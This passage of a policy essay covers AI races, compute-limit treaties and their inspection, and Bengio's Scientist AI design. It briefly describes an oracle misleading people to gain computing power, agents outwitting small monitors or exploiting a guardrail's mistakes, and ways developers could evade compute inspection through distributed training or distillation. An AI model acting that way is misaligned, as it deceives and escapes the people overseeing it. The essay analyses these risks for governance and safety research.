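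Large language models have a similar head start over other ways of building AI, since developers have already bought data centres and written software for these models. But AI developers get more frequent chances to switch to another approach, because they replace their models within months and their chips within several years, while a nuclear plant can operate for more than forty years.

### Technologies that people declined to pursue

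If competition always forced people to develop valuable technologies, there should be few cases in which they held back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for such cases. It counts a case if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harm to others or ethical concerns. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary by Rick Korzekwa, discusses the three that the group had investigated:

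- Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion a year. Climate scientists and activists have prevented even most of the research.
- Many countries have banned or restricted nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build.
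- Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier. Nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

These cases show that social norms and regulators can hold back a technology even when it would bring very large benefits to society. They are weaker evidence about races, because the people who decided would not have received most of the benefits. A cooler planet, for example, helps everyone, no matter who pays to cool it. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and it expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create.

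The vaccine case is the most relevant to AI, since several companies were competing to finish first. A company that broke the rules on human trials would have risked its reputation and might not have received permission to sell its vaccine, so cheating offered little advantage. AI developers generally do not need a regulator's approval to release a model, and requiring it would delay releases more than research.

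Restraint based on norms can also disappear quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on research into cooling the planet, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. AI Impacts doubts that such a taboo would work for AI, because so many researchers have already built careers in the field.

Grace's longer list includes genetically modified humans. Developing that technology might make countries more competitive, but few have tried, even without a formal agreement against it. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people think. That may be true of many technologies, but a technology whose benefits take a generation to appear creates much less competitive pressure than one that can raise a company's revenue within months.

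### Races that never started

We cannot learn from historical cases how often restraint succeeds, because successful restraint may leave few records. If governments consider a weapon and quietly decide against it, historians may never learn that a race was possible. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that many promising technologies were delayed or abandoned even though people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases but says many need much more investigation.

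Other errors make restraint look more common than it was. Some technologies failed because they didn't work well enough. Early electric cars, for example, may have lost to petrol cars because of their batteries rather than any restraint. AI Impacts also picks promising examples of restraint to investigate, so its list doesn't measure how often restraint failed. Some apparent successes involved cheating. A historian writing in 1985 could have counted the ban on biological weapons as a success, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

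To estimate how often restraint works, researchers would have to choose a set of technologies before looking at the outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe come closest to this, since they include failed negotiations as well as successful ones. But they cover only technologies that states used to arm themselves, so their data leave out any weapon that every country decided not to build.

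## How a new paradigm would change who can compete and who can be checked

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of scarce chips, which limits how many developers can compete and gives governments something to inspect. A new paradigm that needed much less compute could let more developers compete and leave governments with less to inspect, though not necessarily at the same time.

### Why frontier training is hard to hide

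*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5. An Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, can do about 10^15 operations per second. If a developer gets half of that speed in practice, training GPT-5 would take 15 days on 100,000 H100s, five months on 10,000 and about 260 years on 16.

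The supply of chips is also easy to watch. A small number of factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of companies for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments find compute easier to regulate than data or algorithms: large training runs use enough electricity for outsiders to detect them, exporters can refuse to sell chips to a developer, and regulators can count operations. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both rules relied on the companies' own figures.

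### An agreement based on compute limits

The most detailed plan for an international ban comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Barnett, who helped write the plan. They think that the only acceptable policy is to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and bring in other countries. Its main rules are these:

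| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together | Only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so somebody with a permitted cluster could not quickly train a prohibited model. However, the cluster would pass the lower threshold in about two weeks, and nobody would be monitoring it. At the same price per chip, 10,000 H100s would cost more than $300 million, excluding buildings, electricity and staff.

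The agreement has to be global because others would eventually catch up with anyone who stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Other proposals also rely on compute limits. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency to set them, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. Governments would make the limits law, and the agency could lower them as algorithms improved.

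### How inspectors would look for a secret programme

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then have to determine whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. The table shows how ready some of the methods are, based mostly on Ansari's ratings.

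| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer used and for how long, but only at that company | Usable now |
| Power and heat monitoring | The location of large data centres, but not whether they train AI or simulate the climate | Usable now for rough detection |
| Software that recognises training from power and network patterns | Training, with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres; untested against deliberate evasion | Usable now where operators cooperate |
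| Counters built into chips | The number of operations performed | Needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |

Ansari points out that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. Nobody has published a study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Nobody has measured whether the available methods would detect a secret programme often enough to sustain a joint pause in Gan's model.

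Inspectors could also track researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them in secret. Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal a secret programme even if its chips were hidden. Tracking researchers would lose most of its value if AI systems could do the research themselves.

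### How the limits could stop working

*The Closing Window* examines how governments could lose the ability to enforce such an agreement. One danger is distributed training, in which a developer trains a single model across many separate clusters. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, 64 permitted clusters of 16 H100s, with chips worth about $32 million in total, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks if the slow connections between them caused no delay. They do cause delays, but researchers at leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise that traffic.

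Algorithmic progress causes a slower but more general problem. Estimates of how fast it reduces the compute needed for a given capability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so a compute limit that is low enough today will be too high later.

A new paradigm could do the same thing suddenly. Barnett considers this more speculative, and not every new paradigm would do it. For example, if a reasoning model became dangerous only when it ran on thousands of chips, inspectors could still watch the large data centres. A paradigm that needed more compute than today's would make inspection easier and make it harder for newcomers to compete.

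Barnett rates the effects of algorithmic progress and new paradigms as almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can withdraw a method that researchers around the world already know. Nor can anyone withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has published the weights, because people could copy it freely and run it on a few chips.

He does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, and he says nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He therefore wants governments to begin with cheaper measures, such as tracking chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. Most of these measures could help governments slow or steer AI as well as stop it, but they would be less useful to governments that relied mainly on legal liability or companies' own reports. He also wants to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections.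 Like existing chip controls, this could make an agreement with China harder to reach.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous model needs 1,000 times as much compute as an agreement allows. If the amount needed falls by a factor of k each year, a developer can train the model within the limit after

ln(1,000)/ln(k) years.

A sudden improvement uses up part of the margin. After a 100-fold jump, for instance, the model needs only 10 times the limit. The table shows how many years remain. Its middle column uses a 7.2-fold jump, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite for the transformer.

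| Yearly fall in the compute needed | No jump | After a 7.2-fold jump | After a 100-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |

The margin of 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. But the example shows why a sudden jump matters more than its effect on the average rate of progress suggests. If the compute needed fell steadily, by 3-fold every year, governments would have years to notice the limit failing and change it, but a new paradigm might give them no warning.

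An agency could preserve the margin by lowering the threshold each year, but it would also have to shrink the clusters that people may keep unmonitored. The permitted size would fall from 16 chips to one in 2.5 years at the slower rate, or in 8 months at the faster one. Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their agreement therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

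Cheaper training lowers the cost of reaching a given capability, but it does not necessarily help newcomers catch up with the leaders. A company with 100 times as many chips can use the cheaper method too, and will stay ahead as long as extra compute keeps improving the results. A new paradigm could therefore let developers evade inspection while the same few companies continued to lead. Newcomers could compete at the frontier only if extra compute brought little benefit or the leaders did not have the new method.

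### Whether compute limits slow the search for new methods

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a limit on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this with 36 innovations used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Barnett estimated how much compute the original experiments behind each innovation had used, then checked which experiments would still have been possible under various compute limits.

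Even a limit as strict as eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a limit on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no total computation because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, although some took many chips to test.

Inventing the transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. That much compute is 1/250 of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring, so inspectors who looked only at compute would have missed it. But companies later spent enormous amounts to get the most out of the transformer.

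The total compute used in the experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If this continues until 2028, a typical innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Limiting compute at that level might slow research, but researchers with less compute would probably also learn to use it more carefully.

The study may understate how much compute innovation takes, because it counts only published experiments. Barnett could not include failed attempts or the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and he left out many of the later tests that showed an idea working at full scale. The study also covers only the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. It is good evidence that limits on compute would not stop people from improving language models, but weaker evidence about how much compute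 discovering a different paradigm would take.

### AI that learns as efficiently as a brain

A small minority of AI safety researchers expect a much more efficient kind of AI to replace language models, perhaps in 5 to 25 years. Their main evidence is that the brain's outer layer, the cortex, has a fairly uniform structure, and that the human genome has room for only a limited amount of design. They conclude that a fairly simple, still undiscovered learning method could produce human intelligence.

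They guess that such a system would take at least 1,000 times less compute to train than the language models of 2022. A thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in roughly a month. Scher and colleagues' agreement would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world might be able to train such a system, so watching the largest data centres would help little.

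They also expect progress to be abrupt. Language models became useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It might look unimpressive until it was almost finished, then go from its first impressive results to superintelligence within two years, with no more than 30 person-years of further research. Because entry would also cost little and the work would be hard to observe, a small group could be far ahead before its rivals or any government took its work seriously.

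Critics reply that developers would first build incomplete, weak versions that need a lot of compute. They might combine these with language models, which would keep progress closer to existing trends. The first system to match human experts might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. On this view, a company with a large cluster would automate much of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Critics also point out that programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which had to be useful.

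The first group answers the point about evolution with an analogy to steam engines. Inventors improved the steam engine gradually, but engineers who copy a finished one part by part may find that it doesn't run until they add the last part. The first group also doubts that adding imitation to a brain-like system would help it.

The disagreement is largely about whether an unfinished version could do anything that language models cannot. The brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but it is little evidence of how useful the first artificial versions would be. If the critics are right, governments would probably see the new paradigm emerging in large data centres, but they would still not have long to act. If the first version needed 1,000 times as much compute as the final one, algorithmic progress would close that gap in 6.3 years if it cut compute needs 3-fold a year, or in 1.7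 years if it cut them 60-fold a year.

### How quickly reasoning models spread

Reasoning models offer a partial test. OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, with open weights, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the same delay by comparing scores on a combined index of capability. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score.

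R1 was cheap to train compared with frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate its training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, the language model underlying R1, and later reported that the further training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000. Neither figure includes earlier experiments, salaries or chip purchases. A developer that already had a good language model could therefore add reasoning for about 5 percent of what the model's final training run had cost. A newcomer would still have to build or obtain the language model first.

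Training R1 took four times the compute that Scher and colleagues' agreement would allow, so the agreement would have prohibited it. But DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train much smaller models to reason, a technique called distillation. Ansari lists distillation among the ways around a compute threshold, since a rule that counts only the compute used to train the small model leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

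In the debate about brain-like AI, this episode fits the critics' expectations better. OpenAI added the new method to an existing language model, and the results improved with more compute. But the episode is weak evidence about what would happen in a real break with language models, because reasoning models still build on them.

Later open-weight models have also followed closed ones within months. The table gives Raschka's figures for the day each developer published the weights.

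| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 71 |
| R1 (2025) | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo (2026) | Amazon | 175 |

These figures show the lag at its shortest, because it grows every day until the next open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. In its latest general estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, so the lag does not seem to have shrunk.

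The lag is longer for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months, as the United States restricts their developers' access to rented chips and American companies make distillation harder.

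Even a lag of this length leaves governments little time. OpenAI began to release Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one will match Astra's cyber skills by about March or April 2027. Governments that wanted to control those skills would then have to monitor how models are used as well as how they are trained.

### Whether a cheaper method eased the race

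DeepSeek's R1 could have reduced competitive pressure by showing that a lead in reasoning models does not last, or increased it by adding a competitor, which raises the danger in most of the formal models. The immediate reactions fit the second effect better. Altman praised R1 in January 2025 and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response. This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's success led a developer to hurry, although it concerns releases rather than the speed of research. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry. Italy blocked the company's app over data protection, and several other governments banned it from official devices.

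Investors at first expected cheaper AI to need fewer chips. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. The large technology companies did not cut their spending. Meta had just announced plans to invest $60–65 billion that year, and in April it raised the figure. Microsoft's chief executive argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for it. Spending was already rising before DeepSeek released R1, so these decisions don't show how much of the later growth was a response to the model.

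DeepSeek's R1 does not seem to have taken much business from its rivals. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is probably an exaggeration, but it suggests that competitors and governments were reacting mainly to what DeepSeek might do next. The same analysts think that newer open models, such as Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

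The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 was similar, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The model cost about half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Less than a week after its release, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions, and accused Chinese companies of improper distillation. Within days, 235 companies signed an open letter against restrictions on open models. Many American businesses evidently gain from cheap competition, even if it makes frontier developers hurry.

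In the short run, cheaper methods seem to have intensified the race. No leading developer has clearly invested less because others could soon copy its work. Some have instead protected their work more closely. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation and that American companies hide their models' reasoning. This may lengthen their lead, but it also makes it harder for rivals to see what they are building. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that makes pacing less stable.

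## Whether a safer paradigm would ease the pressure

DeepSeek's R1 made reasoning models cheaper to train without making them safer. Yoshua Bengio thinks he has found a different kind of breakthrough, one that would lower the safety tax, which is what developers give up to make a system safe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that competition drives companies to take excessive risks because they don't know how to be both competitive and safe. If they had a technique for being both, he said, using it would be to their commercial advantage.

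If a safe design barely reduced speed or performance, a developer that skipped safety would gain almost nothing on its rivals and would still risk accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. Developers would therefore have a selfish reason to be careful. Governments could also require the safe design without fear of losing the lead to another country. Bengio thinks they would still have to regulate, because some companies would take the risk anyway.

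If a safe design also provides most of what people want from AI, such as new medicines and higher productivity, they have less to gain from a riskier system. For example, a risky system might be worth 100 to its owner if it works and −100 if it causes a disaster. An owner with no other AI would accept any chance of disaster below 50 percent. If the owner already had a safe system worth 80, it would accept a chance of disaster p only if 100(1 − p) − 100p > 80, which means p must be below 10 percent. This reasoning is weaker in a contest, where the extra 20 could decide a war or win a market.

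### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop a design he calls Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger of current models to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Language models learn to imitate people, which may include their drive to survive. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them.

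Scientist AI would use the same neural networks and mostly the same text as current AI models, but a different data format and training objective. Software would first label most statements as communication acts, recording who claimed what, where and when. It would treat statements as facts only if they came from a few kinds of source, such as verified proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements. To explain why somebody claimed that the Earth is flat, the network would have to estimate the probability that the Earth is flat. A component called the Explainer would propose other causes for the claim, such as the speaker belonging to a group with false beliefs, and the network would estimate their probabilities too.

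Training produces a predictor that estimates P(y | x, D), the probability that a statement y is true in a context x given the data D. This differs from imitation. Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, and people make it 90 percent of the time if it is true and 60 percent of the time if it is false. Overall, they make it 63 percent of the time, and a model that imitated them would repeat it about that often. But the chance that the claim is true, once somebody has made it, is only 0.09/0.63, or 14 percent.

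The design's safety rests mainly on consequence invariance, a rule that training may reward the predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of past data, never for what happens after people use its answers. Developers may not choose between two versions by comparing their errors after release, though they can add later observations to the data for a new training run. The rule addresses an old worry about AI oracles, systems that only answer questions. An oracle rewarded in training for predicting the future accurately could improve its record by misleading people into giving it more computing power, or by making the world easier to predict.

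Some predictions affect the outcome they predict. If voters trust an AI's election forecast, either candidate might win because the AI named them. The predictor therefore estimates what would happen if the system published a particular forecast. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to publish.

### From a guardrail to an agent

That code includes a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how likely a given harm is with and without an answer before releasing it. The guardrail withholds the answer if it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. For example, if the probability of harm is 0.1 percent without the answer and 1 percent with it, the odds rise about tenfold and the log-odds by 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer. Bengio thinks society should decide how much risk to accept.

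The same guardrail could check the actions of another company's agent. Bengio thinks both kinds of current monitor are flawed, because a capable agent can outwit a small monitor, and a large language model may be as deceptive as the agent it watches.

A predictor can also be made into an agent, using software that queries it for the probability that each possible action will achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then takes the best one. If developers trained the agent separately from the guardrail, it might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio would therefore train one network to estimate both success and harm, and would keep training from pushing the agent towards actions whose harm the guardrail can't estimate reliably. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a subject of current research.

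### The safety case of July 2026

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups all possible predictors into bands by their distance from the ideal predictor, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's starting values are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

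They expect R to be tiny because a serious plot would need many coordinated errors. Suppose a plot could succeed only if the guardrail missed the danger in all of 20 checks, and a randomly chosen predictor had a 10 percent chance of missing it in each. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing it in all 20 would be 10^−20. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for the success of a plot, so nothing steers training towards dangerous predictors.

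The theorem's value depends on those two inputs, and nobody has measured either for a real network. Errors are often not independent, since one false belief about a chemical can affect the answer to every question about it. The theorem assumes that C stays small, which Bengio and colleagues defend with plausible arguments but do not prove.

The argument also covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, questions designed to fool the system, agents built on the predictor or several predictors acting together. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the guardrail will miss it. A network may also hold beliefs that it cannot express in words, and the design only partly solves this problem.

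LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but this does not rule out a safety tax. Even if honesty makes a predictor both more accurate and less deceptive, its developer could lose customers when the guardrail withholds answers. The predictor could also need more compute than a language model to reach the same accuracy.

### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has published more theory than software. The paper sets requirements for the program that labels the data but gives no complete algorithm. On 10 November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described Scientist AI as under construction.

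Bengio plans two kinds of test. LawZero would train small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also continue training a larger existing model with the new objective. The second approach is much cheaper and yields a more capable system, but loses the mathematical guarantee.

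LawZero found that most open-weight models lose benchmark points after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A drop in scores after training a model to be honest would therefore not prove that honesty reduces performance. Nobody appears to have published a comparison that settles how much performance this paradigm gives up for safety.

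LawZero's first product will probably be modest. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the organization's immediate goal is to build a guardrail for existing models and that it hopes to work with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere.

### Tools and specialists instead of general agents

Other proposals would make AI safer by limiting what any one system can do. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants developers to build "tool AI". He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, so a tool should lack at least one of them. A program that predicts protein shapes, for example, can be superhuman without being general or autonomous. Eric Drexler suggests in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many specialised services could together do everything people want from a superintelligence,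 without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

A recent version, proposed by Belova, Kansal and colleagues in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), aims instead to save energy and improve reasoning. They would train small models of perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters, each specializing in one field. Each model would learn from carefully chosen material in its field and from exercises generated from explicit structures, such as maps of medical facts or formal logic. A small general model would split a question, such as whether to approve a new drug, among the legal and biochemical specialists and combine their answers. Some of these systems could run on a phone.

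Such specialist systems might weaken the idea that the race has a single finish line, since a company could lead in medicine and lag in law. But Belova and colleagues expect a growing collection of them to approach the breadth of AGI, and whoever runs the coordinating model could also add autonomy. The collection would also be harder to regulate by compute. Training normally takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens needs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' agreement would require approval for this training run but not prohibit it. This paradigm could therefore make each system less dangerous while letting more developers compete.

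### How much a lower safety tax would change

We can add a safety tax to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. There, a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, c − s. If safety costs k times as much, the score is c − ks, and the same calculation as before gives the leader's safety as

Δ/(ke), up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is its lead and e is its enmity towards its rival. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 40 percent at k = 1 and 80 percent at k = 0.5. It is complete once k falls to 0.4. This supports Bengio's argument, with one large exception. If the lead is zero, safety is zero at any positive k, because even a cheap precaution loses a tied race. The leading companies have been so close in capability that a small tax could still matter.

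The game by Han and colleagues gives a less expected result. A player who skips precautions moves s times as fast as a careful player and wins the whole prize against one, but may lose everything in a setback. The table compares a speed advantage of 1.5 with one of 1.1, which represents a much lower safety tax. The last column shows the results under a different rule, where a player's chance of winning is proportional to its speed.

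| Speed of an unsafe player | Risk above which all earn more if all are safe | Risk above which safe play spreads if the faster player always wins | The same if the chance of winning is proportional to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 45% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% | 13% |

Under the original rule, the range of risks in which players face a dilemma grows from 44 to 61 percentage points. Unsafe play remains almost as tempting because a player who is 10 percent faster still takes everything. Skipping safety stops being advantageous at every level of risk only when the speed advantage disappears completely, so that the players tie and share the prize. If being slightly faster makes a player only slightly more likely to win, the range shrinks from 12 points to 4, which is much closer to what Bengio hopes for. The benefit of a safe design that sacrifices less speed thus depends on how much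 a narrow lead improves the chance of winning, which nobody has measured.

The lower tax does make a common rule more attractive under either version. At risks between 9 and 33 percent, players with the larger speed advantage earn more when all of them take the risk, while those with the smaller advantage would earn more under a rule that made everyone safe. Bengio's claim that a safe design with a lower tax would make regulation easier is therefore better supported than the claim that companies would become safe on their own.

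The amount of compute a safe design can use without slowing its developer too much depends on how research speed responds to compute. In Gan's scenario, research speed rises with the square root of research compute. A developer that used half of its research compute to train an equally large guardrail would work at 71 percent of full speed, and a rival without one would be 1.41 times as fast. To keep the rival at most 1.1 times as fast, the developer could use no more than about 17 percent of its research compute on the guardrail.

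A developer could also take the compute from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this in the same scenario. Customers give up 11.5 percent of their services over the takeoff period, and the developer spends the freed compute on safety research, with the ratio of safety research to customer use highest at the start. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower, without delaying any new capability. This safety tax reduces the developer's revenue instead of its speed. The numbers come from a worked example, but they show that a developer can fund more safety research and keep its technical position if it can afford to provide less service to its customers.

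A safer paradigm may not always be the cheaper choice. At least 73 percent of one frontier company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. Gan finds that, with so much compute in research, safety costs customers less if the company takes the compute for it from capability research, though this slows the company down.

If a safe design needs less compute, developers may also use the compute it frees to go faster. Gan notes that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model racing developers who split the compute they buy between safety and performance. If a new method reaches the same level of safety with 10 units of compute instead of 20, a developer can keep using all 20 for safety and reduce the danger, or move 10 to performance and leave the danger unchanged. If every developer moves the compute, they all go faster and nobody gains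 a lead.

### Less danger or faster safety research

A new design could make AI systems less dangerous directly, or it could help safety researchers work faster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the first effect favours racing and the second favours pacing, so a design that does both could favour either, depending on the size of each effect. With the profit figures from the earlier example, a safety threshold that rises at rate g, and a constant hazard λ above that threshold, pacing is stable if λ/(1 − g) is at least 1, and racing is stable if it is at most 2.

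| Design | λ | g | λ/(1 − g) | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | Racing and pacing |
| Less dangerous | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Racing only |
| Faster safety research | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.0 | Pacing only |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | Racing and pacing |

A less dangerous design can still be an improvement if firms race under it, depending on whether they were racing before. If they were, lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 59 to 33 percent over the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If they had been pacing along the threshold, the chance rises from zero to 33 percent. The record up to 2026, with pauses of a few weeks between releases, looks more like racing.

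Scientist AI could have both effects. Used as a guardrail, it would lower the hazard from existing agents. LawZero also expects it to propose hypotheses for researchers, including AI safety researchers, which would raise g. But it could also help capability researchers, which the model doesn't capture because it holds a racing firm's top speed fixed.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race to deploy a risky technology when players can learn more by waiting. A technology that is already fairly safe leaves less to learn, so players may have less reason to wait.

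### Objections and Bengio's replies

Bengio admits he can't guarantee that Scientist AI will arrive in time, and says the agent version may take years rather than months. He proposes working in stages so that something useful is ready even if the full design isn't. A guardrail made by retraining an existing model could come soon, reduce some of the danger and leave more time for the later stages. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that he also wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems. But a guardrail could make a slowdown harder. The pauses of 2026 followed dangers that developers had found in their own systems, and if a guardrail prevented the visible accidents, developers might see less reason to stop.

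The cost may also be too high. Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training an ordinary model, since it can use the same network designs and methods. He agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the compute. He thinks a guardrail can be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm, but this conflicts with his own warning that a capable agent can outwit a small monitor. An agent version would need as much compute as the leading models. LawZero could not pay for that, even with the C$300 million that Canada and Germany have promised it, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

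Critics of oracles have long argued that a system that can't act and experiment will learn less than one that can. Bengio replies that a good predictor can estimate which experiment researchers would learn the most from, and can learn practical skills from records of what other agents did. He expects such a predictor to outperform current models in unfamiliar situations, because it would learn causes instead of imitating what people say. LawZero has not yet built such a system at scale, so this remains a prediction.

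Caution may be the greater handicap. A Scientist AI should give uncertain answers where it has little data, and its guardrail should then block risky actions. This caution is desirable in banks and armies, where Bengio expects the early versions to sell. But in frontier research almost everything is unfamiliar, and a rival's less cautious system would attempt more of the work.

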